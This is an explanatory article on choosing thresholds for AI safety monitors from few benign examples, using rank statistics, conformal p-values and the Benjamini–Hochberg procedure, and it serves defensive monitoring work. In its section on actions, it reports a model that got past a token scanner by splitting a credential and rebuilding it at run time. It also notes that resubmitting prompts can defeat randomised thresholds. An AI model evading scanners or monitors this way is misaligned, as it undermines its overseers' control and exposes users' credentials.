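# Choosing Anomaly Detection Thresholds from Small Sets of Benign Examples in AI Monitoring

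## Flagging unusual behaviour with only benign examples

An AI monitor is a program that watches another AI system and picks out items to block or review. Many monitors use anomaly detection, which means they give each item a score that rises as the item departs from ordinary use, and flag every item that scores above a threshold. The threshold determines how many harmless items the monitor flags and how many harmful ones it misses. Operators often have to choose it with a few dozen examples they trust to be benign and no harmful ones. The methods for choosing it come largely from the statistics of ranked samples and from conformal inference, a family of techniques that turn scores into decisions with a known error rate.

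### From score to flag

The monitor computes a score for every item, compares it with the threshold, and passes or flags the item. The operator decides separately whether to block a flagged item, send it to a human reviewer, or pass it to a slower and more accurate model.

The item being checked may be an input, such as a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded so that a language model produces what it was trained to refuse. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MTK, a detector that examines a prompt before the model answers. A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, each with its own numerical representation of the prompt. At each layer, MTK ranks a bank of 800 benign and 800 openly malicious prompts by their distance from the new one, then records the average rank of the ten nearest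 benign prompts. Benign prompts tend to keep benign neighbours across layers, while a jailbreak's neighbours change from layer to layer. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector fitted here only to benign prompts, turns the sequence of ranks into one score. MTK is built without any examples of jailbreaks.

For outputs, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used a verifier, a second model that estimates after each step of a response how likely the response is to be safe or correct. The alarm goes off at the first step where this probability drops below the threshold. Subtracting the probability from one gives a score where higher means more suspicious, and the score of the whole response is then the highest score of any step. Longer responses have more chances to trigger the alarm, so Schirmer and colleagues count false alarms per response,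 not per step.

Actions are harder to divide into items. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as file systems, mail clients and web browsers. Zavrak's *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) illustrates the problem with a session in which an agent reads sensitive data from a file and then emails it out. Either call could be routine on its own, but together they amount to theft. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar case from internal use. When a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use an authentication token, the model split the token into two fragments and rebuilt it at run time, so that the complete string never appeared. After such incidents, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may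 let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less.

OpenAI's post gives no numerical score or threshold for this monitor. An example of such a score comes from AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) tested on recorded agent sessions. A language model is given the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and judges whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. In one of the tested versions, the session's score is the highest probability of a positive answer at any step.

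### Why the threshold comes from benign examples, and why these are few

Two rates describe a monitor's performance on live data, the items it scores after deployment. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign live items that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of harmful or anomalous live items that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged. The false-alarm rate depends only on benign scores, so an operator can set an acceptable rate, called the false-alarm budget α, and look for the matching threshold without any harmful examples.

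Fixing the detection rate instead requires harmful examples. For their main results, Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores of attacks in their training data, so that the detector flags 80% of those attacks. That rate carries over to live attacks only if they resemble the training attacks, and operators can seldom assume they will.

Real examples of misbehaviour are rare, which makes it hard to train a detector on them. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and saw about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation at the highest severity. These counts leave out whatever the monitor missed, but they suggest how few examples a developer would have to learn from. Misbehaviour also varies, so a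 detector trained on known examples may miss new kinds. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on benign and malicious prompts. It separated the two well in its training data but left large gaps on families of jailbreak that the data lacked. For agents, *TrajAD* (2026) reports a shortage of datasets with both normal and anomalous runs, and fills the gap by altering correct runs to create anomalies.

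Some kinds of misbehaviour are unknown in advance, and an operator needs to catch them the first time they occur. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) studied this problem in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when certain names appeared in the prompt and by a faulty rule when others did, then fitted detectors using only trusted, correctly answered examples. Some detectors separated the two kinds of behaviour well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

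A score based only on benign data measures departure from ordinary use, not harm. A harmless question can resemble a dangerous one, as in Zhang and colleagues' example, "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?", and a harmful item can look ordinary. A threshold fitted to benign scores limits false alarms but does not guarantee that harmful items will be detected.

Benign examples of general chat prompts are easy to find, and Zhang and colleagues took the 800 in their bank from public collections. Examples from the deployment itself are scarcer. An operator who connects a new tool, or opens a system to a new group of users, has no past examples of that use. Agent runs also take time and money, since a model must work through a whole task to produce each example. In Zavrak's study, eight models attempted the main benchmark's 80 tasks, which yielded 605 usable benign sessions. Human checking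 limits the numbers further. Unchecked logs are larger, but they may contain the attacks that the monitor should catch, a problem known as contamination. Confidentiality also often puts an agent's prompts and internal reasoning out of reach, according to *TraceAegis* (2025), which therefore relies on logs of tool calls alone.

### Two uses of the same scarce data

Benign examples do two jobs in a monitor. Scoring examples shape the score itself, as the benign prompts in MTK's bank do. The reference set supplies the scores from which the operator works out the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues write the relation as

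τ = Q₁₋α({ s(x; R) : x in C }),

where s(x; R) is the score of item x given the data R behind the score, C is a separate benign set, and Q₁₋α is the quantile that leaves a share α of the scores above it. (Their names differ from those used here: they call R "reference data" and C "calibration data".) A change in C moves only the threshold. A change in R alters every score, and usually the threshold with it.

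The second effect can be large. Tehabsim and colleagues redrew MTK's bank of prompts several times while keeping the test prompts and the other random parts of the detector fixed. On the model Mistral-7B, the detection rate for one family of jailbreaks ranged from zero to 100% depending on which bank was drawn. They caution that differences between banks did not consistently exceed the uncertainty from sampling test prompts, so the choice of bank can matter greatly but may not always be the main source of variation.

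The examples used to compute scores should not also be used to set the threshold. Suppose the score is the distance from an item to its nearest scoring example. Each scoring example is its own nearest neighbour, so a threshold computed from those same examples would be zero, and the monitor would flag every new item that was not an exact copy of an old one. Less extreme detectors have a smaller bias in the same direction. They fit the data they have seen more closely than new data, so the threshold comes out too low and false alarms exceed the budget. In their formal description of MTK, Zhang and colleagues take the threshold from the same benign prompts that trained the isolation forest, although in their main experiments they set it on part of a validation set.

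In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) explain that the standard guarantee on false alarms requires separate examples for building the anomaly score and setting the threshold. With forty examples, an even split leaves twenty for each. They also describe schemes that rotate the examples through both roles, but these require more computation and give a weaker guarantee. If a usable score already exists, perhaps built from public prompts, the operator can use all forty examples to set the threshold.

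### Quantiles, independence and exchangeability

A quantile is the value below which a given share of scores falls. For a false-alarm budget of 5%, the ideal threshold is the 0.95 quantile of all benign live scores. The operator can't observe all of those scores, so they estimate the quantile from the reference set. The simplest way is to sort the reference scores and count down from the highest.

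The estimate is only useful if the reference scores have a known relation to the live ones. The most familiar relation is independence, which means that knowing one score gives no information about another. Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which holds if reordering the scores leaves their joint distribution unchanged. A new benign item is then equally likely to take any rank among them. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws can be dependent. For example, prompts drawn at random without replacement from one fixed log are exchangeable, even though each draw changes what remains for the next.

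One option is to set the threshold at the highest score among five benign reference prompts. If those five and a later benign prompt are all drawn at random from a week's log, and no scores tie, the sixth prompt has a one in six chance of scoring highest and causing a false alarm. But if the prompts are in date order and users have been pasting in longer and longer documents, the scores may rise over time (for example, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and then 7). The newest prompt then nearly always scores highest, so the same threshold flags nearly every new benign prompt. These scores are not exchangeable, because their order carries information. Hennhöfer and colleagues name data collected over time or across space as common cases where the exchangeability assumption fails.

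Agent runs can break exchangeability in a less visible way. Zavrak trained a classifier on simple features of tool calls, such as the tool's name and the length of its response, and measured how well it ranked attacked sessions above benign ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.898 when the training and test data included sessions from the same tasks, but only 0.640 when the tasks were separate. Sessions from one task evidently have much in common, so a reference set drawn from a few tasks is not exchangeable with a live run of a new task, however many runs it holds.

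### Base rates

Even a threshold that exactly meets its target false-alarm rate can produce mostly false flags. If a service handles one million items a day, ten of them harmful, a 1% false-alarm rate on the 999,990 benign items gives about 10,000 false flags, and an 80% detection rate gives eight true ones. A reviewer would have to open about 1,250 flagged items, on average, to find one that is harmful.

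The share of flags that are true is called precision. If π is the share of harmful items in the traffic, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, precision equals πD / (πD + (1 − π)F). With ten harmful items in a million, F dominates the result:

| False-alarm rate | False flags a day | True flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 8 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
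| 0.01% | 100 | 8 | 7% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 8 | 44% |

The column of eights is optimistic, because a lower false-alarm rate requires a higher threshold, which will usually miss more of the harmful items.

Published tests seldom reproduce these conditions. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent monitors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They also recalculated the precision of one of their own detectors for traffic with 2% attacks, which is still a far higher share than in the example above. The precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

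How many exchanges an operator can flag depends on how much work each flag creates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system that ran on production traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The first stage, which used little compute, sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a stronger classifier, and the full system refused 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, that would be about 55,000 sent to the stronger classifier and 500 refused. A first-stage threshold that flags this much traffic would be intolerable if a person had to review every flag, but it is acceptable when a flag only requires some extra computation.

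### Why a good ranking does not supply a threshold

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Zavrak's comparison above used this measure.

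AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged but makes any previous threshold useless. It also averages over the whole range of false-alarm rates, most of which no operator would accept. Suppose every harmful item scores above 95% of the benign items and below the remaining 5%. The AUROC is 0.95, which most papers would report as strong. But with a false-alarm budget of 1%, the threshold lies among the top benign scores, above every harmful item, and the detection rate is zero. Tehabsim and colleagues measured gaps of this kind in real jailbreak detectors.

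Computing an AUROC requires harmful examples, so an operator who has none must rely on figures that someone else obtained with other attacks and other benign traffic. The operator must still set the threshold from their own benign scores. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses perhaps the simplest rule, setting the threshold at the highest score in a validation set of safe inputs. The expected false-alarm rate under that rule depends on how many safe inputs the set contains.

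## Setting the threshold by rank

When no scores tie, setting the threshold at the highest of n benign scores gives an expected false-alarm rate of 1/(n + 1), as in the earlier example with five reference prompts. The same argument applies to lower-ranked scores, so an operator with enough examples can choose the rank whose expected rate matches the false-alarm budget.

### The rule and its proof

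The operator sorts the n reference scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in place

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Statisticians call the score at a given place an order statistic. The monitor flags every item that scores strictly above the threshold. With 39 references and a budget of 5%, k is 40 × 0.95 = 38, so the threshold is the second-highest score.

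The proof assumes that the scoring method was fixed before it met any of these items, and that the n reference scores and the score of a new benign item are exchangeable. Put the new score into the list, which now has n + 1 entries. The new score lies above the kth lowest reference score exactly when it lies above the kth lowest entry of the longer list, since a score that high leaves the first k places as they were. At most n + 1 − k entries can lie above the kth lowest. Under exchangeability the new item is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 entries, so the chance that the monitor flags it is at most

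(n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The inequality holds because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). If no scores tie, the chance equals the fraction on the left. Rounding up to get k adds less than 1, so without ties the expected false-alarm rate is at most 1/(n + 1) below the budget.

The guarantee holds regardless of the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the detector. A detector that gave every item a random score would also meet the 5% budget, but it would catch only about 5% of harmful items. The guarantee is an average over possible reference sets, so the rate for any particular set can be well above or below it.

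### The rank p-value

The same decision can be written as a p-value, which is how most of the literature presents it. For an item with score s, the rank p-value is

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1).

The monitor flags the item if p ≤ α. The two rules agree because an item scores above the reference score in place k exactly when at most n − k reference scores are as high as its own. Its p-value is then at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is the largest multiple of 1/(n + 1) that does not exceed α. The p-value also lets an operator change the budget later without returning to the reference scores.

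The one added to the numerator and denominator counts the new item itself. Without it, an item that outscored every reference would have a p-value of zero, and the monitor would flag it under any budget, even though a benign item outscores all n references with probability 1/(n + 1). With 20 references and a budget of 5%, the monitor would flag any item that scored above the second-highest reference, since at most one of the 20 references would score as high. The expected false-alarm rate would then be 2/21, or 9.5%, almost double the budget.

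### How many references a budget needs

With the correction, 20 references and a 5% budget give k = ⌈21 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈19.95⌉ = 20, so the threshold is the highest reference score, and the expected false-alarm rate is 1/21, or 4.8%.

With ten references, the formula gives k = ⌈10.45⌉ = 11, but there are only ten scores. No finite threshold can guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5%, so a monitor that follows the rule flags nothing. The smallest p-value that ten references can produce is 1/11, or 9.1%, so no item can reach 5%. An operator who uses the highest of the ten scores as the threshold anyway should expect to flag 9.1% of benign items.

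This smallest p-value, 1/(n + 1), is the resolution floor. The budget α must be at least this large, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. A budget of 5% requires at least 19 references, 1% requires 99, and 0.1% requires 999. The service described earlier, with ten harmful items in a million, needed a false-alarm rate of 0.001% to reach 44% precision, which takes at least 99,999 references.

Extra examples beyond the minimum do not help steadily, as the figures for a 5% budget show:

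| Reference scores | Threshold | Expected false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 0% |
| 19 | highest | 5.0% |
| 20 | highest | 4.8% |
| 38 | highest | 2.6% |
| 39 | second highest | 5.0% |
| 59 | third highest | 5.0% |

With 19 to 38 reference examples, the threshold is the highest reference score. That score can rise but not fall as examples are added, so the monitor comes to flag a smaller share of benign items than the operator allowed, and probably misses more harmful ones. With 39 examples, the threshold can drop to the second-highest score.

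The floor also applies to thresholds set from harmful examples to limit misses. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested 23 models that judge agents' instructions, aiming to miss at most 5% of violations. Ray set each model's threshold using half of 35 example violations, and all 23 thresholds blocked everything.

### Ties and randomised p-values

Many monitors produce coarse scores, such as a language model's rating of suspicion from 1 to 10, so several references will share each rating. The guarantee still holds because the p-value includes every reference that ties with the new item, but the monitor may flag far fewer items than the budget allows. Suppose three of 20 references have a rating of 10. A new item rated 10 gets a p-value of 4/21, or about 19%. No item can score higher, so a monitor with a budget below 19% never flags anything.

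Randomised tie-breaking recovers the unused budget. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, write A for the number of references strictly above the new score, E for the number equal to it, and U for a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The randomised p-value is

p* = (A + (E + 1)U) / (n + 1).

The random number places the new item at an arbitrary position in the group made up of that item and the E references that match it (E + 1 items in total). For a benign item, p* is then spread evenly between 0 and 1, with or without ties, so a 5% budget gives an expected false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. In the example, an item rated 10 gets a p* between 0 and 0.19, and the monitor flags it about 26% of the time.

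Statisticians often call these values "smoothed" p-values. The word has a different meaning in "smoothed quantiles", which interpolate between reference scores or fit a curve to them.

Randomisation also removes the resolution floor. With ten references and no ties, an item that outscores all of them gets a value between 0 and 1/11, which falls below 5% with probability 0.55. A benign item outscores all ten with probability 1/11, so it is flagged with probability 0.55/11, or 5%. This gives the operator a working rule with ten examples, but only because the monitor does not flag a random 45% of the items that outscore every reference. Two identical items can receive different decisions, and an attacker who can resubmit a prompt for a fresh draw will eventually get it through. Deng and Fu conclude that randomisation can yield detections where the ordinary p-value allows none, but that it does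 not generally substitute for more reference data.

Deng and Fu also show that small changes to the randomisation can break the guarantee. When several new items fall in the same gap between reference scores, each gets its own random number. Assigning these numbers in order, with the smallest going to the highest score, can make a benign item's p-value too low too often, because a benign item that scores above a harmful one in the gap always gets the smaller of their two numbers. Another variant spreads each p-value evenly over the interval down to the next lower value that the reference set can produce. With three references and scores that take only three values, they found a case where a benign item's p-value is at most 0.75 with probability 0.763, slightly more than a valid rule allows. More generally, they prove that any adjustment that sometimes lowers an exactly valid p-value and never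 raises it makes it invalid.

### Screening a batch

An operator who reviews a day's log looks at many p-values together and may care more about precision than about the false-alarm rate. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are false, counted as zero when there are no flags, so it is roughly one minus precision.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) keeps the false discovery rate below a target q. It sorts the m p-values in the batch from smallest to largest and compares the jth p-value with a limit of jq/m. It then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and flags that item and every item before it. For example, suppose a batch of ten items has p-values of 0.004, 0.013, 0.033, 0.038 and six values above 0.2. With a target of 10%, the first four limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The third p-value exceeds its limit, but the fourth does not, so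 BH flags the first four items.

The original proof of BH assumed independent p-values, but rank p-values computed from one reference set are not independent. If the reference set happens to contain unusually low scores, every benign item in the batch looks more suspicious than it should. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for outliers with conformal p-values*, studied how this shared error affects methods that combine or compare p-values.

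The effect is serious for some methods, such as Fisher's combination test, which merges all the p-values in a batch into one statistic to judge whether the batch contains any anomaly. Bates and colleagues show that any two benign rank p-values have a correlation of only 1/(n + 2), but these small correlations add up over a large batch. When the batch is three times the size of the reference set and both are large, a Fisher test meant to raise a false alarm on 5% of wholly benign batches does so on 20.5% of them. This rate approaches 50% as the batch grows relative to the reference set. An operator who wants a single alarm for a batch therefore can't use Fisher's test with the textbook cut-off, but Bates and colleagues derive a corrected one.

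BH remains valid because the p-values of benign items tend to rise and fall together, since higher reference scores raise every p-value in the batch. Bates and colleagues prove that rank p-values satisfy positive regression dependence, which means that if one benign item's p-value is larger, the other p-values in the batch are at least as likely to be large. Benjamini and Yekutieli had already shown that BH is valid under this condition, so the false discovery rate is at most q times the benign share of the batch. Like the guarantee for a single item, this one holds on average over reference sets.

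The proof by Bates and colleagues assumes that scores have no ties and that benign items are independent of one another and of the reference data. Later work relaxes these assumptions. According to *The Randomized BH Procedure* (2026), the reference scores and the benign scores in the batch need only be exchangeable conditional on the anomalous scores. Deng and Fu prove the result for randomised p-values under the same condition, with ties allowed, provided each item gets its own independent random number.

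Without positive dependence, the standard remedy is to divide the target q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) simulates a search through 200 regions of physics data, ten of which contain a signal, with one reference set for all of them. Ordinary BH with a 10% target placed the cutoff just past the ten true signals. Correcting for 200 tests would have reduced the target from 10% to 1.7%, but the result of Bates and colleagues makes that reduction unnecessary.

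### What BH costs in references

When harmful items are rare, BH needs a much larger reference set than a fixed budget does. To flag a single item among 1,000 at a target false discovery rate of 10%, BH requires a p-value no larger than 0.1/1,000, or 0.0001. The resolution floor is that low only if the reference set contains at least 9,999 examples.

Smaller reference sets can still support BH if many items in the batch are anomalous. To flag j items, BH requires their p-values to be no larger than jq/m, and none can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). As Deng and Fu point out, BH must therefore flag at least m/(q(n + 1)) items, rounded up, or none at all. For a batch of 1,000 and a 10% target, this gives:

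| Reference scores | Smallest p-value | Fewest items BH can flag |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.048 | 477 |
| 40 | 0.024 | 244 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 1 |

With 40 references, BH flags nothing unless about a quarter of the batch looks more unusual than nearly everything in the reference set. That could happen in a coordinated attack, but not in a normal day's traffic. If ten items in a million are harmful, BH needs 999,999 references to flag them, even if the detector ranks those ten above everything else.

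Randomised p-values technically remove this limit but do little to improve detection. With 99 references, an item that scores above all of them has a 1% chance of getting a randomised p-value below 0.0001. In a batch of 1,000, about ten benign items will also outscore all 99 references, and randomisation can't distinguish a harmful item from them.

BH also needs the whole batch before it can produce any decisions. That suits a nightly review of logs but not a monitor that must decide whether to block a tool call. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that versions of BH exist for items arriving one at a time, but that these are more conservative because they can't use later p-values.

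### Making the same examples serve twice

If the operator must also fit the detector to benign data, splitting forty examples evenly between fitting and setting the threshold raises the resolution floor to 1/21. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) defines several schemes that use every example for both the detector and the threshold. With forty examples, these schemes lower the floor to 1/41 and give each detector more training data.

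The leave-one-out scheme, also known as the jackknife, fits forty detectors, each on 39 of the examples, and uses each detector to score the example left out, which gives forty reference scores. Cross-validation leaves out more examples at a time. With ten folds, the operator fits ten detectors, each on 36 examples, and scores the four left out. The bootstrap version fits many detectors, 100 in the experiments, each on forty draws with replacement from the forty examples. Each sample omits about 37% of the examples, and an example's reference score is the median, or another summary, of its scores from the detectors whose samples omitted it.

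The operator can then score a live item in two ways. In the basic version, the operator fits one final detector to all forty examples and compares its score for the live item with the forty reference scores. In the version marked with a plus sign, the operator keeps all the detectors. For each reference example, the operator scores both that example and the live item with the detector or group of detectors fitted without that example, then compares the two scores. To get the p-value, the operator counts the comparisons in which the reference example scores at least as high as the live item, adds one, and divides by 41.

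Neither version gives reference scores that are exactly comparable with live ones. In the basic version, the live item is scored by a detector fitted to 40 examples, while each reference is scored by a detector fitted to 39. If the score is the distance to the nearest known example, the live item has one more possible neighbour, so its distance tends to be slightly shorter. That error is small and makes false alarms rarer. But suppose a detector adds 100 to its scores whenever it is fitted to an even number of examples. Every live score would then be 100 too high relative to the references, and the monitor would flag nearly everything. The basic version is reliable only if the detector is stable, meaning that adding or removing one example hardly changes it.

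The plus version avoids this failure because the same detector scores both items in each comparison. Each comparison is fair, but the forty comparisons use forty different detectors, so the results do not form the single ranking of 41 exchangeable scores that the proof of the rank rule requires. To get such a ranking, the operator would have to add the live item to the pool and refit the detectors with all 41 examples treated alike, and repeat this for every new live item. Hennhöfer and Preisach avoid this extra computation, so they call their p-values approximations and claim no finite-sample guarantee for either version. They also leave open whether the p-values have the positive dependence that BH requires.

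| Scheme, with forty examples | Detectors fitted | Reference scores | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 1 | 20 | exact, on average over reference sets |
| Leave-one-out | 40, plus a final one in the basic version | 40 | approximate |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 10, plus a final one in the basic version | 40 | approximate |
| Bootstrap | 100, plus a final one in the basic version | 40 | approximate |

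The plus versions cost more in use as well, since a leave-one-out monitor would have to run forty detectors on every live item.

### What the experiments found

Hennhöfer and Preisach compared the schemes on eight standard anomaly detection datasets, none of them from AI monitoring, with 223 to 11,183 observations each. The detectors were isolation forests, nearest-neighbour distances, and INNE, an isolation method based on nearest neighbours. For each dataset, they drew 25 sets of normal examples and tested each set on 100 batches containing about 10% anomalies. They applied BH with a 10% target. The split method divided the normal examples between fitting and thresholding, while the other schemes used all of them for both.

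On the four smaller datasets, the schemes that reuse examples detected far more. These are the average detection rates for the nearest-neighbour detector, with the plus version of each scheme:

| Dataset | Split | Leave-one-out | Ten-fold | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 7% | 60% | 59% | 64% |
| Ionosphere | 1% | 28% | 26% | 25% |
| WDBC | 38% | 77% | 77% | 78% |
| Breast | 35% | 77% | 74% | 77% |

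The resolution floor explains much of the difference. In WBC, the smallest dataset, half of the normal observations is at most 111 examples, and the split leaves about 55 of them as references. By the formula above, BH with a 10% target must flag at least about 18% of a batch or nothing, although only about 10% of the batch is anomalous. With all 111 examples as references, the minimum falls to about 9%, just below the anomalous share. An operator who applies a fixed 5% budget to each item should expect a smaller gain, because even 20 references are enough for that budget.

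The advantage shrank on larger datasets and did not appear in every case. On Satellite, which has 6,435 observations, isolation forests detected 39% of anomalies with a split and 39% to 40% with the plus versions. On WDBC, they detected 23% with a split but 19% with the bootstrap plus version.

The average false discovery rate of the plus versions never exceeded 10.4%, which Hennhöfer and Preisach consider compatible with the 10% target given the number of trials. The basic versions also stayed close to the target in most cases. The clear exception was the basic bootstrap with INNE on the Musk dataset, where 18.9% of flags were false on average. The stability assumption is meant to exclude this kind of failure, which an operator with only benign examples would struggle to notice before deployment.

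The nonconform package of Hennhöfer and colleagues implements all of these schemes. Its plus versions combine the detectors' scores for a live item before comparing the result with the reference scores. This differs from the 2024 definition, so the 2024 results may not apply exactly. In a demonstration of the ordinary split on a public dataset, an isolation forest with 1,000 references and a 20% false discovery target detected 99% of anomalies, and 18% of its flags were false. According to the package paper, several popular detectors, including ECOD and COPOD, do not work with rank p-values. Their scores do not come from a function that stays fixed after fitting, so reference and live scores are not comparable. A monitor that keeps adapting to live traffic would have the same problem.

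The package can also set a threshold for an existing detector without refitting it, using a separate set of benign examples. This option is probably the most relevant to AI monitoring, where the score often comes from a language model that the operator can't retrain. The exact guarantee then applies. With forty benign examples and a 5% false-alarm budget, the threshold is the second-highest score, and the expected false-alarm rate is 2/41, or 4.9%.

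## How many independent benign examples are needed

The expected false-alarm rate of 4.9% for a threshold set on forty examples is an average over possible reference sets, but the operator deploys only one threshold. If the examples are independent, simple probability gives both the distribution of that threshold's true false-alarm rate and the number of examples needed to make a bad threshold unlikely.

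### The spread around the average

Let F be the true false-alarm rate, the share of all benign live items that score above the threshold. Suppose the n reference scores are independent draws from the distribution of benign live scores, without ties, and the threshold is the rth highest of them. (In terms of the place k used earlier, r = n + 1 − k.)

To find the chance that F is greater than some rate x, mark the score that exactly a share x of benign items exceed. F is greater than x when the threshold lies below this mark, which happens when fewer than r of the references score above it. Each reference does so with probability x, so the number above the mark has a binomial distribution, and

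P(F > x) = Σ C(n, j) xʲ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to r − 1,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. This is the upper tail of a beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters r and n − r + 1. In short, F follows Beta(r, n − r + 1). Its mean is r/(n + 1), the same expected rate as before. The shape of the score distribution again plays no part. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that ties only make the law cautious, provided the monitor flags nothing that merely equals the threshold.

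When the threshold is the highest reference, the formula reduces to P(F > x) = (1 − x)ⁿ. With 20 references the mean is 1/21, or 4.8%, but the true rate exceeds 5% for 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of reference sets. For one set in twenty it exceeds 13.9%, nearly three times the budget. The table gives the same figures for larger sets, with the threshold that the rank rule picks for a 5% budget:

| Reference scores | Threshold | Average rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Rate exceeded for one set in twenty |
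|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | highest | 4.8% | 36% | 13.9% |
| 40 | second highest | 4.9% | 40% | 11.3% |
| 59 | third highest | 5.0% | 43% | 10.3% |
| 99 | fifth highest | 5.0% | 44% | 9.0% |
| 999 | 50th highest | 5.0% | 48% | 6.2% |

More examples make large overshoots rarer, but the chance of any overshoot climbs towards one half. This happens because the rank rule sets the average rate to the budget, and the true rate falls on either side of it. An operator who can accept 6% when the budget is 5% need not worry about this with 999 examples. With 20 or 40, the overshoot can be large enough to overwhelm a review team.

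### The minimum for a stated confidence

The alternative is to require that the true rate stay within the budget for all but a small share δ of reference sets, or with confidence 1 − δ. The highest reference score is the strictest threshold that the data can supply. If even that threshold overshoots too often, the operator needs more data. The condition is (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, and taking logarithms gives

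n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For 95% confidence and a 5% budget, this is 58.4, so the operator needs 59 examples. Other combinations follow in the same way:

| False-alarm budget | On average | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − α) is close to −α when the budget α is small. Therefore, 95% confidence requires roughly 3/α examples, three times the minimum for control on average.

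Requiring confidence that the false-alarm rate is within the limit takes more examples, and it also raises the threshold, so the monitor misses more harmful items. With 59 references, 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5% requires setting the threshold at the highest score. The expected false-alarm rate is then 1/60, or 1.7%, which leaves two thirds of the allowance unused as a guard against an unlucky set of references. The threshold can drop to the second-highest score only with at least 93 references, and to the third-highest with at least 124.

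Forty benign examples are fewer than the 59 needed for 95% confidence that the false positive rate is under 5%, but they still support weaker claims. Setting the threshold at the highest of the forty scores gives 87% confidence that the rate is under 5%, or 95% confidence that it is under 7.2%. Which of these an operator should prefer depends on how harmful it would be to exceed the stated rate, which can't be determined from the scores.

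The confidence level applies to a single use of the procedure. A company that sets twenty monitors at 95% confidence should expect up to one of them, on average, to exceed its budget. An operator who keeps drawing reference sets until the threshold looks convenient has no guarantee. Gao adds that the bound does not cover several user groups at once or a series of redeployments in which each threshold depends on the last.

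### Corrections for small reference sets

Two recent proposals use the beta law to choose the rank. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, calls his version the small-sample beta correction. The user supplies a budget α, a tolerance δ and the number of references. For each rank r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the algorithm computes the probability that the true rate is within the budget. It returns the largest r for which that probability is at least 1 − δ, or "infeasible" if no rank qualifies. Zwart uses the method to control how often a classifier's set of possible labels omits the correct one. Mathematically, this omission is the same event as a benign item scoring above a threshold.

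A second version of the correction applies to a finite window of live items, such as the next hundred. An operator who counts false alarms in a window sees two kinds of luck, one from the reference set and one from which items happen to arrive. The number of false alarms then has a beta-binomial distribution, which is a binomial whose rate is itself a draw from the beta law. Zwart simulated a million reference sets of each size, with a budget of 10%, a tolerance of 10% and windows of 100 items:

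| Reference scores | Uncorrected threshold | Windows over budget | Corrected threshold | Windows over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5th highest | 39.6% | 2nd highest | 4.8% |
| 100 | 10th highest | 40.8% | 6th highest | 9.6% |
| 200 | 20th highest | 41.3% | 13th highest | 9.7% |
| 500 | 50th highest | 41.5% | 34th highest | 9.5% |

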